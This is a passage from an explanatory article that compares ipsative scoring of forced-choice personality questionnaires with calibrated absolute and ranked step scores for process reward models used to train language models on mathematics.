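| Result | Ratings | Ipsative scores |
|---|---|---|
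| Lowest and highest average score of any person | −1.56 to 1.44 | −0.13 to 0.12 |
| Standard deviation of people's average scores | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Average correlation between traits | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Median reliability (coefficient alpha) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Average correlation with the bonus | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Traits with a negative correlation with the bonus | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

The ipsative averages aren't all exactly zero because the researchers standardized each scale separately after adding up the points. Even so, almost no one can score high or low overall. One person's ratings were below average on most traits, but ipsative scoring raised most of those scores to offset a few very low ones.

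The correlations between traits also followed the algebra, since −1/15 is about −0.07. Principal component analysis of the ratings gave four fairly natural groups, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. The same analysis of the ipsative scores gave contrasts, including drive against agreeableness. Ratings can describe a person as both driven and agreeable, but within a block, choosing a statement about drive means passing over one about getting along with people.

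The drop in reliability from 0.84 to 0.72 is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the format rather than the fixed total. Alpha depends on assumptions that the ipsative scores violate, and a five-point rating gives more information about a statement than a comparison with three others does.

The correlation between a trait's rating score and its ipsative score ranged from 0.50 for resilience to 0.73 for competitiveness, with a median of 0.68. The two scores are clearly related, but at the median they share slightly less than half of their variation, so they would often disagree about which of two applicants has more of a trait.

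The fixed total could do the most practical damage in predicting job performance, because an employer who trusted the ipsative results might start to prefer inflexible applicants. Ipsative scores for flexibility and persuasiveness had statistically significant negative correlations with the bonus, of −0.21 and −0.13, while the ratings had weak positive correlations of 0.09 and 0.02. For self-control, the correlation was a significant 0.21 with the ratings and −0.04 with the ipsative scores.

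Subtracting the mean explains some of these changes better than others. Doing this to the ratings would give about −0.15 for persuasiveness, which is close to the actual figure, but only about −0.07 for flexibility. The rest must come from chance or other differences between the formats, which is unsurprising with 219 people.

The ratings shouldn't be treated as the truth either, because people who agree with everything, or who think well of themselves in general, get high average ratings whatever their traits are. But the level of the ratings doesn't seem to have been only noise. If average scores varied as much among the call center workers as in the main sample, a worker's average rating would have had a correlation of about 0.3 with the bonus, nearly as high as that of conscientiousness, the trait most correlated with it. This could mean that strong workers have more of most of the traits,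 or that confident people earn larger bonuses. Either way, ipsative scoring discarded information related to performance. Most of this loss comes from the scoring method rather than from having people choose between statements, because a statistical model of how people compare statements can recover much of the level from the same answers.

### Baron's defense of large tests

The best-known defense of ipsative scores accepts the algebra but argues that its effects are small in tests with many scales. Baron (1996), in *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement*, conceded that standard analyses fail when a test has few scales or when the scales have strong positive correlations. But with about 30 weakly related scales, Baron found that reliability analyses gave robust results. The large majority of people also had both high and low scores, so a forced-choice format would be unlikely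 to distort their profiles much.

This works because a person's high and low scores mostly cancel out when the scales are unrelated. The average of k unrelated standardized scores has a standard deviation of 1/√k across people. For 30 scales that is 0.18, so subtracting each person's average changes little. But if every pair of scales has the same positive correlation a, the variance of the average is a + (1 − a)/k, which stays above a no matter how many scales there are.

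For this case Clemans derived the correlation between an absolute score and its ipsative version:

corr(xᵢ, yᵢ) = √[(k − 1)(1 − a)/k]

| Number of scales | Unrelated traits (a = 0) | Weakly related traits (a = 0.2) | Strongly related traits (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
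| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first several scales. After that, the correlation between the traits matters much more than their number. Thirty strongly related scales do worse than two unrelated ones, and adding more strongly related scales would barely help. Baron's defense therefore depends on the traits being weakly related at least as much as on having many of them.

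The Occupational Personality Questionnaire meets both conditions. It measures 32 traits and has separate rating and forced-choice versions. *Doing Less but Getting More* (Brown and Bartram, 2009) compared the two versions for 551 people, mostly human resources professionals and consultants, who took both within a few days. People's average ratings varied less than on the 16-trait questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.29 rather than 0.51. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 8% of people were more than 0.5 from the middle, compared with about a third on the shorter test. This supports Baron's claim that few people have profiles that are high or low overall.

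Ipsative scores still don't distinguish those few people, though. Average ratings ranged from −0.86 to 0.84, but average ipsative scores ranged only from −0.07 to 0.06. Baron's argument is about the typical profile, but an employer may be looking for the unusual applicant who is strong in nearly everything.

The median correlation between the two versions was 0.71, hardly better than the 0.68 on the 16-trait questionnaire. Clemans's formula suggests that this small difference does not count against Baron. The spread of the average ratings implies that the 32 traits had an average correlation of only about 0.05, so if the fixed total were the only source of disagreement, the two versions would correlate at about 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the 16-trait questionnaire. Most of the disagreement on the larger test must therefore come from measurement error, the difference in format or the days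 between the two sittings.

Brown and Bartram's evidence on job performance also mostly supports Baron. They compared the forced-choice scores of 835 directors and senior managers with ratings from their own managers. Most of the correlations were about the same under ipsative scoring as under a model without a fixed total. But ipsative scores for conscientiousness correlated at −0.13 with persuasiveness and −0.10 with oral communication, compared with −0.04 and 0.01 under the other model. That model also used a shortened version of the test, so the fixed total may not explain the whole difference.

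Large tests have drawbacks as well. The forced-choice version needed 13 statements per trait to reach the reliability that the rating version reached with six to eight, at least as measured by alpha. This made it 104 blocks long, with four statements to compare in each block. Baron also accepted that ipsative data remained unsuitable for factor analysis even with many scales, so a large test doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the traits are related.

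Many tests measure too few things to use this defense. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017) describes a test in which people rank seven statements per block, one for each of seven value systems. The expected average correlation between its ipsative scores is −0.17. Among 1,217 professionals and students, people's average scores ranged only from −0.11 to 0.10.

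Merk and colleagues still prefer ranking to rating because they think of values as priorities that people use to choose between options. On this view, someone who rates all seven systems as very important hasn't revealed much. The argument is reasonable for finding out what a person will put first, but it doesn't help with comparing how much two people care about, say, personal success, and Merk and colleagues use a different scoring model for that.

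### When relative scores predict better

Hontangas reports in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests* that Closs and Johnson and colleagues, who criticized ipsative scores, considered them suitable for comparing one person's traits with each other, which can be useful in counseling. They objected to using the scores to select employees.

Even so, ratings won't necessarily predict better than ipsative scores. The algebra compares ipsative scores with absolute scores of the same quality, but real ratings may be worse because people can exaggerate them or give the answers that sound best. *It's All Relative* linked stronger ipsativity to weaker construct validity, meaning that the scores reflected the intended traits less well, but also to greater resistance to faking.

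Clemans described a case in which relative scores predicted better than absolute ones. Wright had written rating scales for the same traits as the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a forced-choice test. Talbott used both to predict ten outcomes, and the forced-choice test had the higher multiple correlation for eight. Clemans took this as a sign that some traits are hard to measure directly, and concluded that nobody should consider a set of absolute measures superior until data show that it contains more information.

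## The case for calibrated absolute step scores

Clemans's caution about absolute measures of people seems just as sensible for reward signals, although this extension is an inference. A raw step score of 0.8 may go to both sound steps on easy problems and doubtful steps on hard ones, even though it looks absolute. People who favor absolute step scores therefore want calibrated ones, so that 0.8 means the same chance of turning out well in every response.

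Calibrated scores preserve information about how good a response is overall, which within-response normalization discards. If response B's scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are calibrated, a reader can tell that B is poor without seeing response A. This matters most for tasks where no program can check the answer, because there may be no reliable outcome reward to provide that information.

### Correct steps and likely success

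A step can turn out well by being correct, which is the usual target of a PRM, or by leaving the model likely to reach a correct answer, which is the target of a critic. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, call the second quantity the success probability:

p = Pr(the model eventually gives a correct answer | the problem and the steps so far)

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) took 800 wrong answers that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had given to hard mathematics problems, and used a larger model to find the first wrong step in each. Qwen3-1.7B then tried to finish each problem four times from just before that step and four times from just after it. It succeeded in 13.3% of the attempts from before the step and 6.9% of those from after it. Including a randomly chosen step instead made almost no difference, which suggests that many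 of the flagged steps were real errors.

If the larger model was right, every step before the flagged one was correct, so a correctness score should be close to 1 for those steps. A success score for the same steps should be only about 0.13. At the flagged step, the correctness score should drop to nearly 0, but the success score should only halve, because the small model sometimes recovered from the mistake.

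### Training on labels and success rates

To train a PRM on correctness, developers usually ask people to mark the first wrong step in each solution. If the PRM gives step t a probability rₜ of being correct, the log-probability that the first error is at step j is

log p(j) = log(1 − rⱼ) + Σₜ<ⱼ log rₜ

Suppose a PRM gives three steps probabilities of being correct of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the label puts the first error at step 3. The label then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, under the PRM, and training adjusts the PRM to raise it. This is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, on every step up to and including the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) leaves out later steps because "correct" no longer has a clear meaning for them. For example, a step can follow logically from a false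 premise.

Success probabilities don't require anyone to label steps. Developers take a partial solution, have a model complete it N times, and count the K completions that reach the right answer. The success rate q̂ = K/N then becomes the target in the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −q̂ log p − (1 − q̂) log(1 − p)

If 4 of 16 completions succeed, the target is 0.25. Predicting 0.25 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.56, the lowest possible, while predicting 0.75 gives 1.11. When a PRM can't distinguish between several partial solutions, its best prediction is their average success rate. Training with this loss should therefore produce calibrated scores on problems similar to those in training, as long as the same model completes the solutions.

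The success rates are noisy. With 16 completions and a true probability of 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.125. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of completions needed for precise estimates by starting with six and adding more, up to 32, only while the estimate remains uncertain. These labels can also mislead because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and more completions don't fix that problem. Gadetsky and colleagues regard labels inferred from final answers as a complement to labels of actual correctness, not a replacement.

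### Two measures of calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction ŷ and what actually happened, y:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (ŷ − y)²

Here y is 1 or 0 for a correctness label, or a success rate between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and then compares the averages in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − average outcome|

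If a quarter of all steps score about 0.8 and only 60% of those are correct, that bin adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the ECE. Lower is better for both measures.

A low ECE doesn't mean a PRM is useful. Suppose half of all steps are correct. A PRM that gives every step 0.5 has an ECE of 0, although it can't tell correct steps from wrong ones. Another PRM that gives 0.9 to every correct step and 0.1 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0.1. The second PRM has the better Brier score, 0.01 versus 0.25. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to decide which method is best.

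### Overestimated success

Park and colleagues compared PRM scores with the success rates of six language models on MATH500, a standard set of competition-style problems, and on the harder AIME exams from 2024 and 2025. Their main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had done best among small open models in an earlier benchmark. It consistently overestimated success, most of all on AIME.

To fix this, the researchers start with 500 problems from the MATH training set. The model that will later solve problems writes several solutions to each one, then completes every partial solution several times. The share of completions that reach the correct answer is that partial solution's success rate. The researchers then replace the PRM's final layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, because the true probability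 should fall below it only one time in ten.

Training makes a quantile cautious by charging more for errors in one direction. For quantile β, with prediction r̂ and observed success rate p̃, the loss is

β · max(0, p̃ − r̂) + (1 − β) · max(0, r̂ − p̃)

For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.18 when the prediction is 0.2 too high and 0.02 when it is 0.2 too low. The researchers used the 50% quantile as the repaired score, and the table shows its ECE.

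| Model solving the problems | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

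On MATH500, the original errors were largest for the two Llama models, which were also the weakest at solving the problems. On AIME this pattern reverses, and the weakest model has the smallest error. The MATH500 pattern returns if every bin counts equally, however many steps it contains. The PRM's scores were probably about right for most of the weakest model's AIME steps but far too high for a small number of them.

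The repair reduced ECE for every model. The best figure, 0.004, is the least informative because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems on a single attempt, so a PRM that always predicted a value near zero would do almost as well. But when every bin is weighted equally, the repair slightly increased the error for two models on MATH500.

Simpler corrections did worse, especially on AIME. Temperature scaling, for instance, makes all scores more or less extreme by the same rule, so two steps with the same raw score always get the same corrected score. The quantile layer uses the PRM's internal representation of the text, so it can lower the score of a step in a hard problem more than that of a similar step in an easy one.

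The size of the improvement isn't settled. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tested their own version of quantile regression with the same PRM and the same six models. Their version reduced ECE on AIME by 25% on average, while the figures in the table above amount to an average reduction of 82%. The two papers also report different errors for the unrepaired PRM, so their setups weren't identical.

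Ma and her coauthors also found that predicted quantiles can cross, so that a higher quantile gets a lower value, which is impossible in a real distribution. They instead used optimal transport to learn an increasing mapping from PRM scores to observed success rates. This prevents crossing, and it reduced ECE on AIME by 52%, but the remaining error was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six models. The method also can't fix a PRM that ranks steps poorly.

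### Choosing how many samples to draw

Park and colleagues use the repaired scores to decide how many solutions a model should write. If each solution is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n are wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance C of at least one correct solution, the model needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a 95% target and a p of 0.5, the formula gives 4.3, so five solutions are enough. If p is really 0.2, the model needs 14, and five solutions include a correct one only 67% of the time. The calculation needs the actual value of p. A within-response weight can't supply it, and an inflated score gives too small a number.

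In their experiment, the target was 99% and the maximum was 64 solutions. The PRM had to estimate p from the problem alone. The unrepaired PRM allowed an average of 1.04 solutions per MATH500 problem, so it must have given nearly every problem a success probability of at least 0.99. This average was the same for all six models because the PRM had no information about which one would answer. This is a harsh test for a PRM trained to judge steps, but it shows the risk of treating a raw score as a probability.

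For the repaired PRM, the researchers used the cautious 10% quantile. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote an average of 15 solutions per MATH500 problem and solved 83.7% of the problems, compared with 79.9% with a single attempt and 85.4% with 64. On AIME, the repaired PRM saved little, because every model still used at least 91% of the maximum of 64 solutions. Even so, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved only 18.0% of the problems, compared with 26.7% when it always wrote 64 solutions. The gap is about five problems out of 60, and some of it may be chance.

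The formula also assumes that something can identify the correct solution once the model has written it. The researchers kept the original PRM for this, since choosing the highest score depends only on the order of the scores, which can be right even when the probabilities are wrong.

### Scores with a reliability estimate

Two steps can both score 0.8 even though the evidence for one score is much stronger. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built a PRM called BetaPRM that predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the prediction is more certain. Together these define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the true success probability. Its standard deviation is

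σ = √[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)]

If μ is 0.8, a κ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.18, and a κ of 63 gives 0.05.

BetaPRM learns from the number of successes in 16 completions. Training raises the probability that its Beta distribution assigns to the observed count, so a narrow distribution in the wrong place has a high loss, while a wide one has a moderate loss whatever the count. A second loss term directly penalizes high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate.

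To choose between responses, Li and colleagues average μ over the steps and subtract a penalty for each step whose σ is above a threshold. They trained both BetaPRM and a standard PRM on four base models and tested this method on four sets of visual mathematics and reasoning problems. When choosing the best of 16 responses, BetaPRM was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the standard PRM. It was about equally good at detecting wrong steps.

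The reliability estimates also saved computation. The model writes a few responses and stops if the best one is clearly ahead even after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it returns to another promising response, cuts it off at the first low-scoring step (or, if there is none, the most uncertain step), and writes new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 responses, and accuracy rose slightly on every test. Replacing the learned uncertainty with √[μ(1 − μ)] from a standard PRM lowered accuracy and usually used more tokens.

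These results show that BetaPRM is good at choosing responses, which is not the same as being calibrated. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both response selection and calibration for four PRMs on four visual reasoning benchmarks. One of the PRMs, DreamPRM, learns how much weight to give each type of training data. The figures are averages over the benchmarks, with three training runs for each PRM.

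| PRM | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.209 | 0.257 | 54.96 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.65 |
| DreamPRM | 0.230 | 0.286 | 55.58 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.50 |

BetaPRM chose slightly better responses than the standard PRM even though its probabilities were less accurate. Qiao and colleagues' BayesianPRM did best on all three measures.

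### When a different model continues

BayesianPRM addresses a problem that better training alone can't solve. The success rates in the training data come from one model, but a different model may continue the response later. Qiao and colleagues split a PRM's error into two parts:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the success probability of the model that produced the training labels, and q₂ is that of the model now writing the response. Suppose a PRM gives a step 0.85, where q₁ is 0.80 and q₂ is 0.50. The total error is 0.35. The PRM's own error is 0.05 of this, and the other 0.30 comes from the change of model and would remain even if the PRM had learned its training data perfectly.

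BayesianPRM has 20 small scoring heads on top of one language model. Each head includes a fixed random component, which keeps the heads from all learning the same predictions. A separate network, trained on data not used to train the heads, gives more weight to the heads that best explain the observed successes for similar steps. This is meant to reduce the first part of the error.

To reduce the second part, the method shifts weight toward lower-scoring heads. It multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the lower one gets about 98% of the weight and the final score is 0.604. This strong penalty keeps the final score close to the lowest score among the heads that the network rates as reliable.

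This correction lowers scores regardless of which model is writing, so it would make the error worse if the current model were stronger than the one that produced the labels. Qiao and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between benchmarks, which is consistent with this concern.

Labels based on completions by the model that will later write the responses improve calibration more directly. In a separate test, the researchers trained the weighting network on such completions, and BayesianPRM's average ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.126. Quantile regression with completions from the same model reached 0.187. But developers who rely on these labels need new ones for every model, and during reinforcement learning the model changes with every update. Correctness scores avoid this problem because a step's correctness doesn't depend on which model writes the next step.

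### A judge calibrated with 100 labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor use correctness scores from a 26-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions without writing any text. They ask the model whether each step is correct, and it assigns a probability to each option. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because language models tend to favor options in certain positions.

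They then calibrate the probabilities with a correction called Platt scaling, which has only two parameters:

calibrated score = σ(a · logit(raw score) + b)

The calibrated score is σ(a · logit(p) + b), where p is the raw score, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns a logit back into a probability. For judging final answers to mathematics problems, the fitted values are a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which change a raw score of 0.8 to 0.71 and a raw score of 0.5 to 0.36.

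The test of step scores used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first error. The "100 labels" in the table are 100 labeled solutions. The softmax judge is a model of similar size whose probabilities come from its prediction of the next word.

| Step scores | ROC-AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax judge, no labels | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
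| Softmax judge, 100 labels | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 100 labels | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Decision model, no labels | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Decision model, 100 labels | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Calibrating the decision model with 100 labels reduced its ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. Its ROC-AUC didn't change because calibration adjusts the scale of the scores without reordering the steps. After calibration, all three methods have a similarly low ECE, but their Brier scores still differ because the decision model is better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

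Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the model to train Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In the main experiment, the reward was the calibrated probability that the final answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% from training with the answer key and 72.8% from random rewards. The softmax judge, calibrated in the same way, was less accurate on the responses it scored during training. Training with it gave 75.5%, but with only one training run each, the difference from 76.8% could be due to chance. Because the reward was one score for the whole response, these results are evidence for calibrated absolute rewards in general, not for step scores in particular.

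A second experiment, on 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, did use information about steps. When all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong, they all get zero from the answer key, so every GRPO advantage is zero too. Relative weights can't help because they only multiply those zeros. The researchers instead gave each wrong answer a reward equal to half its progress score. The progress score is the expected fraction of the answer's steps before the first error. If the decision model assigns probability 1 to the first error being in the last of four steps, the progress score is 0.75 and the reward is 0.375.

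This gave GRPO a training signal in the 42% to 51% of groups where every answer was wrong. The trained model solved 75.7% of MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a model trained with the answer key alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The theoretical case for absolute step scores on hard problems is therefore stronger than the evidence from these results.

### New problems and new domains

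Calibration on one set of problems may not hold on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their correction for final answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and it failed on the hard ones. In a run that used those 1,758 hard problems but not the answer key, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The decision model still ranked answers well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89. Training raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, 1.2 points below the result with the answer key, though that gap could be due to chance.

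The same correction worked fairly well for general knowledge questions and instruction-following tests, with an ECE of about 0.07 on both. On code, the ECE was 0.142, and answers that scored above 0.9 before the correction were right only 74% of the time. Refitting the correction on 100 labeled code answers lowered the ECE to 0.090. A judge that reads code without running it can easily miss a rare input that makes the program fail, and calibration can only make its scores more cautious.

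## The case for comparisons tied to a fixed reference point

A judge that scores every step too generously needs recalibrating, but it may still pick the better of two steps. Comparisons don't depend on a shared scale, which is their main appeal in both questionnaires and reward models. But it is hard to recover from them how strong a person's traits are, or how good a response's steps are, in absolute terms.

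Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that people's choices on forced-choice questionnaires are sound but the traditional scoring is flawed. That scoring treats a first-place ranking as a high rating, when it shows only that the statement fits the person better than the others it was ranked against. Scoring with a model of how people choose avoids this mistake, but it can recover a person's absolute trait level only if their choices depend on that level.

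### How people choose between statements

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that every option has a psychological value for a person, and that the person picks the option with the highest value. On a personality questionnaire, the value is how well a statement seems to describe the person. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares treat the value t of a statement as a sum:

t = μ + λη + ε

Here η is the person's level of the trait that the statement measures, and λ is the statement's loading, which is how strongly its value depends on that trait. The average value across people is μ, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer. If ε follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing statement 1 over statement 2 is

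P = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)]

The terms ψ₁² and ψ₂² are the variances of the two ε terms, and Φ turns the result into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Psychologists call this a Thurstonian item response model. A ranking of four statements amounts to six such choices. Marking only the most and least fitting statements settles five of the six choices and leaves the order of the middle two statements unknown.

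If both traits rise by the same amount c, the numerator changes by (λ₁ − λ₂)c, which is zero when the loadings are equal. The table gives the probability of choosing statement 1 when the two statements have the same average value and each value has a variance of 1. Traits are measured in standard deviations from the population average.

| Loadings of statements 1 and 2 | Both traits at −1 | Both traits at +1 | Trait 1 at +1, trait 2 at −1 |
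|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When two statements have equal loadings, a person who is low on both traits chooses between them exactly as a person who is high on both does, so no scoring method can tell the two people apart from this choice. Unequal loadings give a little information about the level of the traits. A negative loading, as in "I often miss deadlines", gives much more, but a choice between a positive and a negative statement no longer shows which trait is higher. A statement with a loading of zero works as an anchor because it is equally attractive at every level of every trait, so a choice between it and another statement depends only on the trait that the other statement measures.

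The model can also estimate a person's overall level from correlations between traits. Suppose two of three traits tend to go together and the third is unrelated to them. A person who ranks both related traits above the third probably has an above-average total. If every pair of traits has the same correlation, the differences between a person's traits contain no information about their average.

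### The same answers, scored again

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares used this model to rescore the choices of the 610 people who had both rated and ranked the statements in a 16-trait questionnaire. People's average scores ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, compared with −0.13 to 0.12 under ipsative scoring. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.40, not far below the 0.51 for ratings. The average correlation between traits rose from −0.07 to 0.12. Principal component analysis grouped the traits much as it had for the ratings.

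Median reliability rose from 0.72 to 0.80, but the two figures come from different formulas. The formula for the 0.80 figure leaves out the links between choices in the same block, an omission that inflated reliability estimates by about 3% in earlier simulations. Some of the improvement also comes from the model using related traits to estimate each trait.

Among the 219 call center workers, five traits had statistically significant correlations with the performance bonus, all positive, from 0.19 to 0.26. The misleading correlation for flexibility shrank from −0.21 to −0.05, and the one for persuasiveness from −0.13 to −0.03. The average correlation across the 16 traits rose from zero to 0.09, still below the 0.15 for ratings. That gap could mean that the model recovered only part of the level, or that something else raises both self-ratings and bonuses.

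Rescoring hardly changed how well the choices agreed with the ratings on any single trait, with the median correlation rising from 0.68 to 0.70. It mostly improved agreement across the whole profile. The median distance between a person's two profiles fell from 3.91 to 3.02 on a measure that accounts for correlations between traits.

Every statement in this questionnaire is positive, so the recovered level must come from unequal loadings and correlations between traits, which are both weak sources. A wider spread of averages doesn't prove that the right people got the high averages. Ratings can't show for certain whether they did, because ratings have their own biases.

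### Simulated people with known traits

*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) avoids this problem by simulating people whose true traits were set in advance. The simulated questionnaires measured between 5 and 30 traits with blocks of three statements. The researchers varied the loadings, the correlations between traits and the number of people, and compared the Thurstonian model with traditional scoring.

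When half of the statements were negative, both methods recovered people's average levels well. Traditional scoring succeeds here because a person choosing between a positive and a negative statement gets a point for both traits if they pick the positive one and no points if they pick the negative one. Totals then differ between people, so the scores are no longer fully ipsative.

When every statement was positive, traditional scoring gave everyone the same total. The Thurstonian model did better, but its scores remain partly ipsative. The correlation between true and estimated averages never exceeded 0.85, even with 30 traits, high loadings and realistic correlations between traits. When the traits were unrelated, the estimates' correlation with the true averages was low, and adding traits didn't help. Schulte and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of its information about these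 averages from the correlations between traits and much less from differences in loadings.

The remaining error was also large for individuals. With 30 traits, 1,000 people, and loadings and correlations like those of a widely used personality test, the typical error was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for traditional scoring. A 95% interval for an average person would extend 0.90 standard deviations in each direction, a range that includes 63% of the population.

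These results weaken the claim that scoring alone is at fault. Even simple scoring recovers the level when the test has the right mix of positive and negative statements, and the better model recovers part of it from positive statements alone. But negative statements undermine the main reason for using forced choice, because an applicant choosing between "I keep calm under pressure" and "I often miss deadlines" can easily see which answer an employer prefers.

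Studies of real questionnaires don't consistently favor the Thurstonian model either. Schulte and colleagues describe five comparisons with traditional scoring. One found that Thurstonian scores correlated more consistently with outside measures, and two found little difference. Another found similar agreement with other tests of the same traits but problems distinguishing different traits. In the fifth, Thurstonian scores had an average correlation of 0.00 with job performance, compared with 0.38 for traditional scores. Fully ipsative scores could hardly average 0.38 across all the traits in a test, so that comparison probably covered selected traits or used a test that was only partly ipsative.

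Mathematical analysis and further simulations in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) gave more encouraging results, suggesting that well-designed comparative tests can be accurate enough for decisions about individuals while still reducing faking. Since Bürkner also worked on the 2020 simulations, the two papers probably differ less about the model than about how much better test design can achieve.

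### Dividing points and adding ratings

Some questionnaires ask people to divide a fixed number of points, often 100, among several statements. The answers resemble segment weights that sum to a constant, and they say more than a ranking because they show how strongly a person prefers one statement to another. Brown (2016), in *Thurstonian Scaling of Compositional Questionnaire Data*, extended Thurstone's approach to such answers. The extended model works with the logarithm of the ratio between two statements' points, X₁ and X₂:

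log(X₁/X₂) = δ + λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂ + ε

The constant δ is the difference in the statements' general appeal. The level drops out again if the loadings are equal and is hard to estimate if they are similar. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*, where 512 people divided points among statements about four kinds of values. The software gave a warning that the model might not be identified, meaning that different sets of estimates could fit the answers equally well.

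Chen and colleagues instead set every loading to 1 and required each person's four scores to add up to zero. This made the estimates stable but also made the scores ipsative by design. A researcher can use them to compare how strongly two people prefer success to tradition, but not how much each cares about success.

The same algebra applies to softmax weights, although treating steps as statements is an inference. At a temperature of 1, the log of the ratio of two weights equals the difference between the original scores. For the first two steps of response A, log(0.367/0.332) = 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.8. Every step therefore has the same loading, and no analysis of the weights alone can recover the level.

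A more direct solution is to add a few absolute ratings. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* (Xiao, Liu and Li, 2017) simulated tests that combined choices between pairs of statements with five-point ratings of other statements. It measured reliability as the squared correlation between true and estimated traits. The figures below are for tests with ten questions per trait and no pairs that mixed a positive and a negative statement.

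| Share of questions that are ratings | Two traits, 20 questions | Five traits, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Replacing four choices with four ratings more than doubled the reliability of the two-trait test. Part of the gain may be unrelated to the level, since a five-point rating contains more information than a choice between two options. Ratings also bring back the biases that forced choice was meant to reduce, so Xiao and colleagues recommend using ratings for statements with no obviously desirable answer. The equivalent in reward modeling would be to rank most steps and collect absolute labels for a few, but this extrapolates from simulated questionnaires.

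### Ranking steps against a fixed zero

The closest counterpart in reward modeling is the Process Q-value Model (PQM), a process reward model from *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024). Li and Li trained it by ranking the steps of each response against each other and against a fixed zero. A step's score, Q, represents the logit of the probability that the response will reach the right answer after that step, so a Q of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

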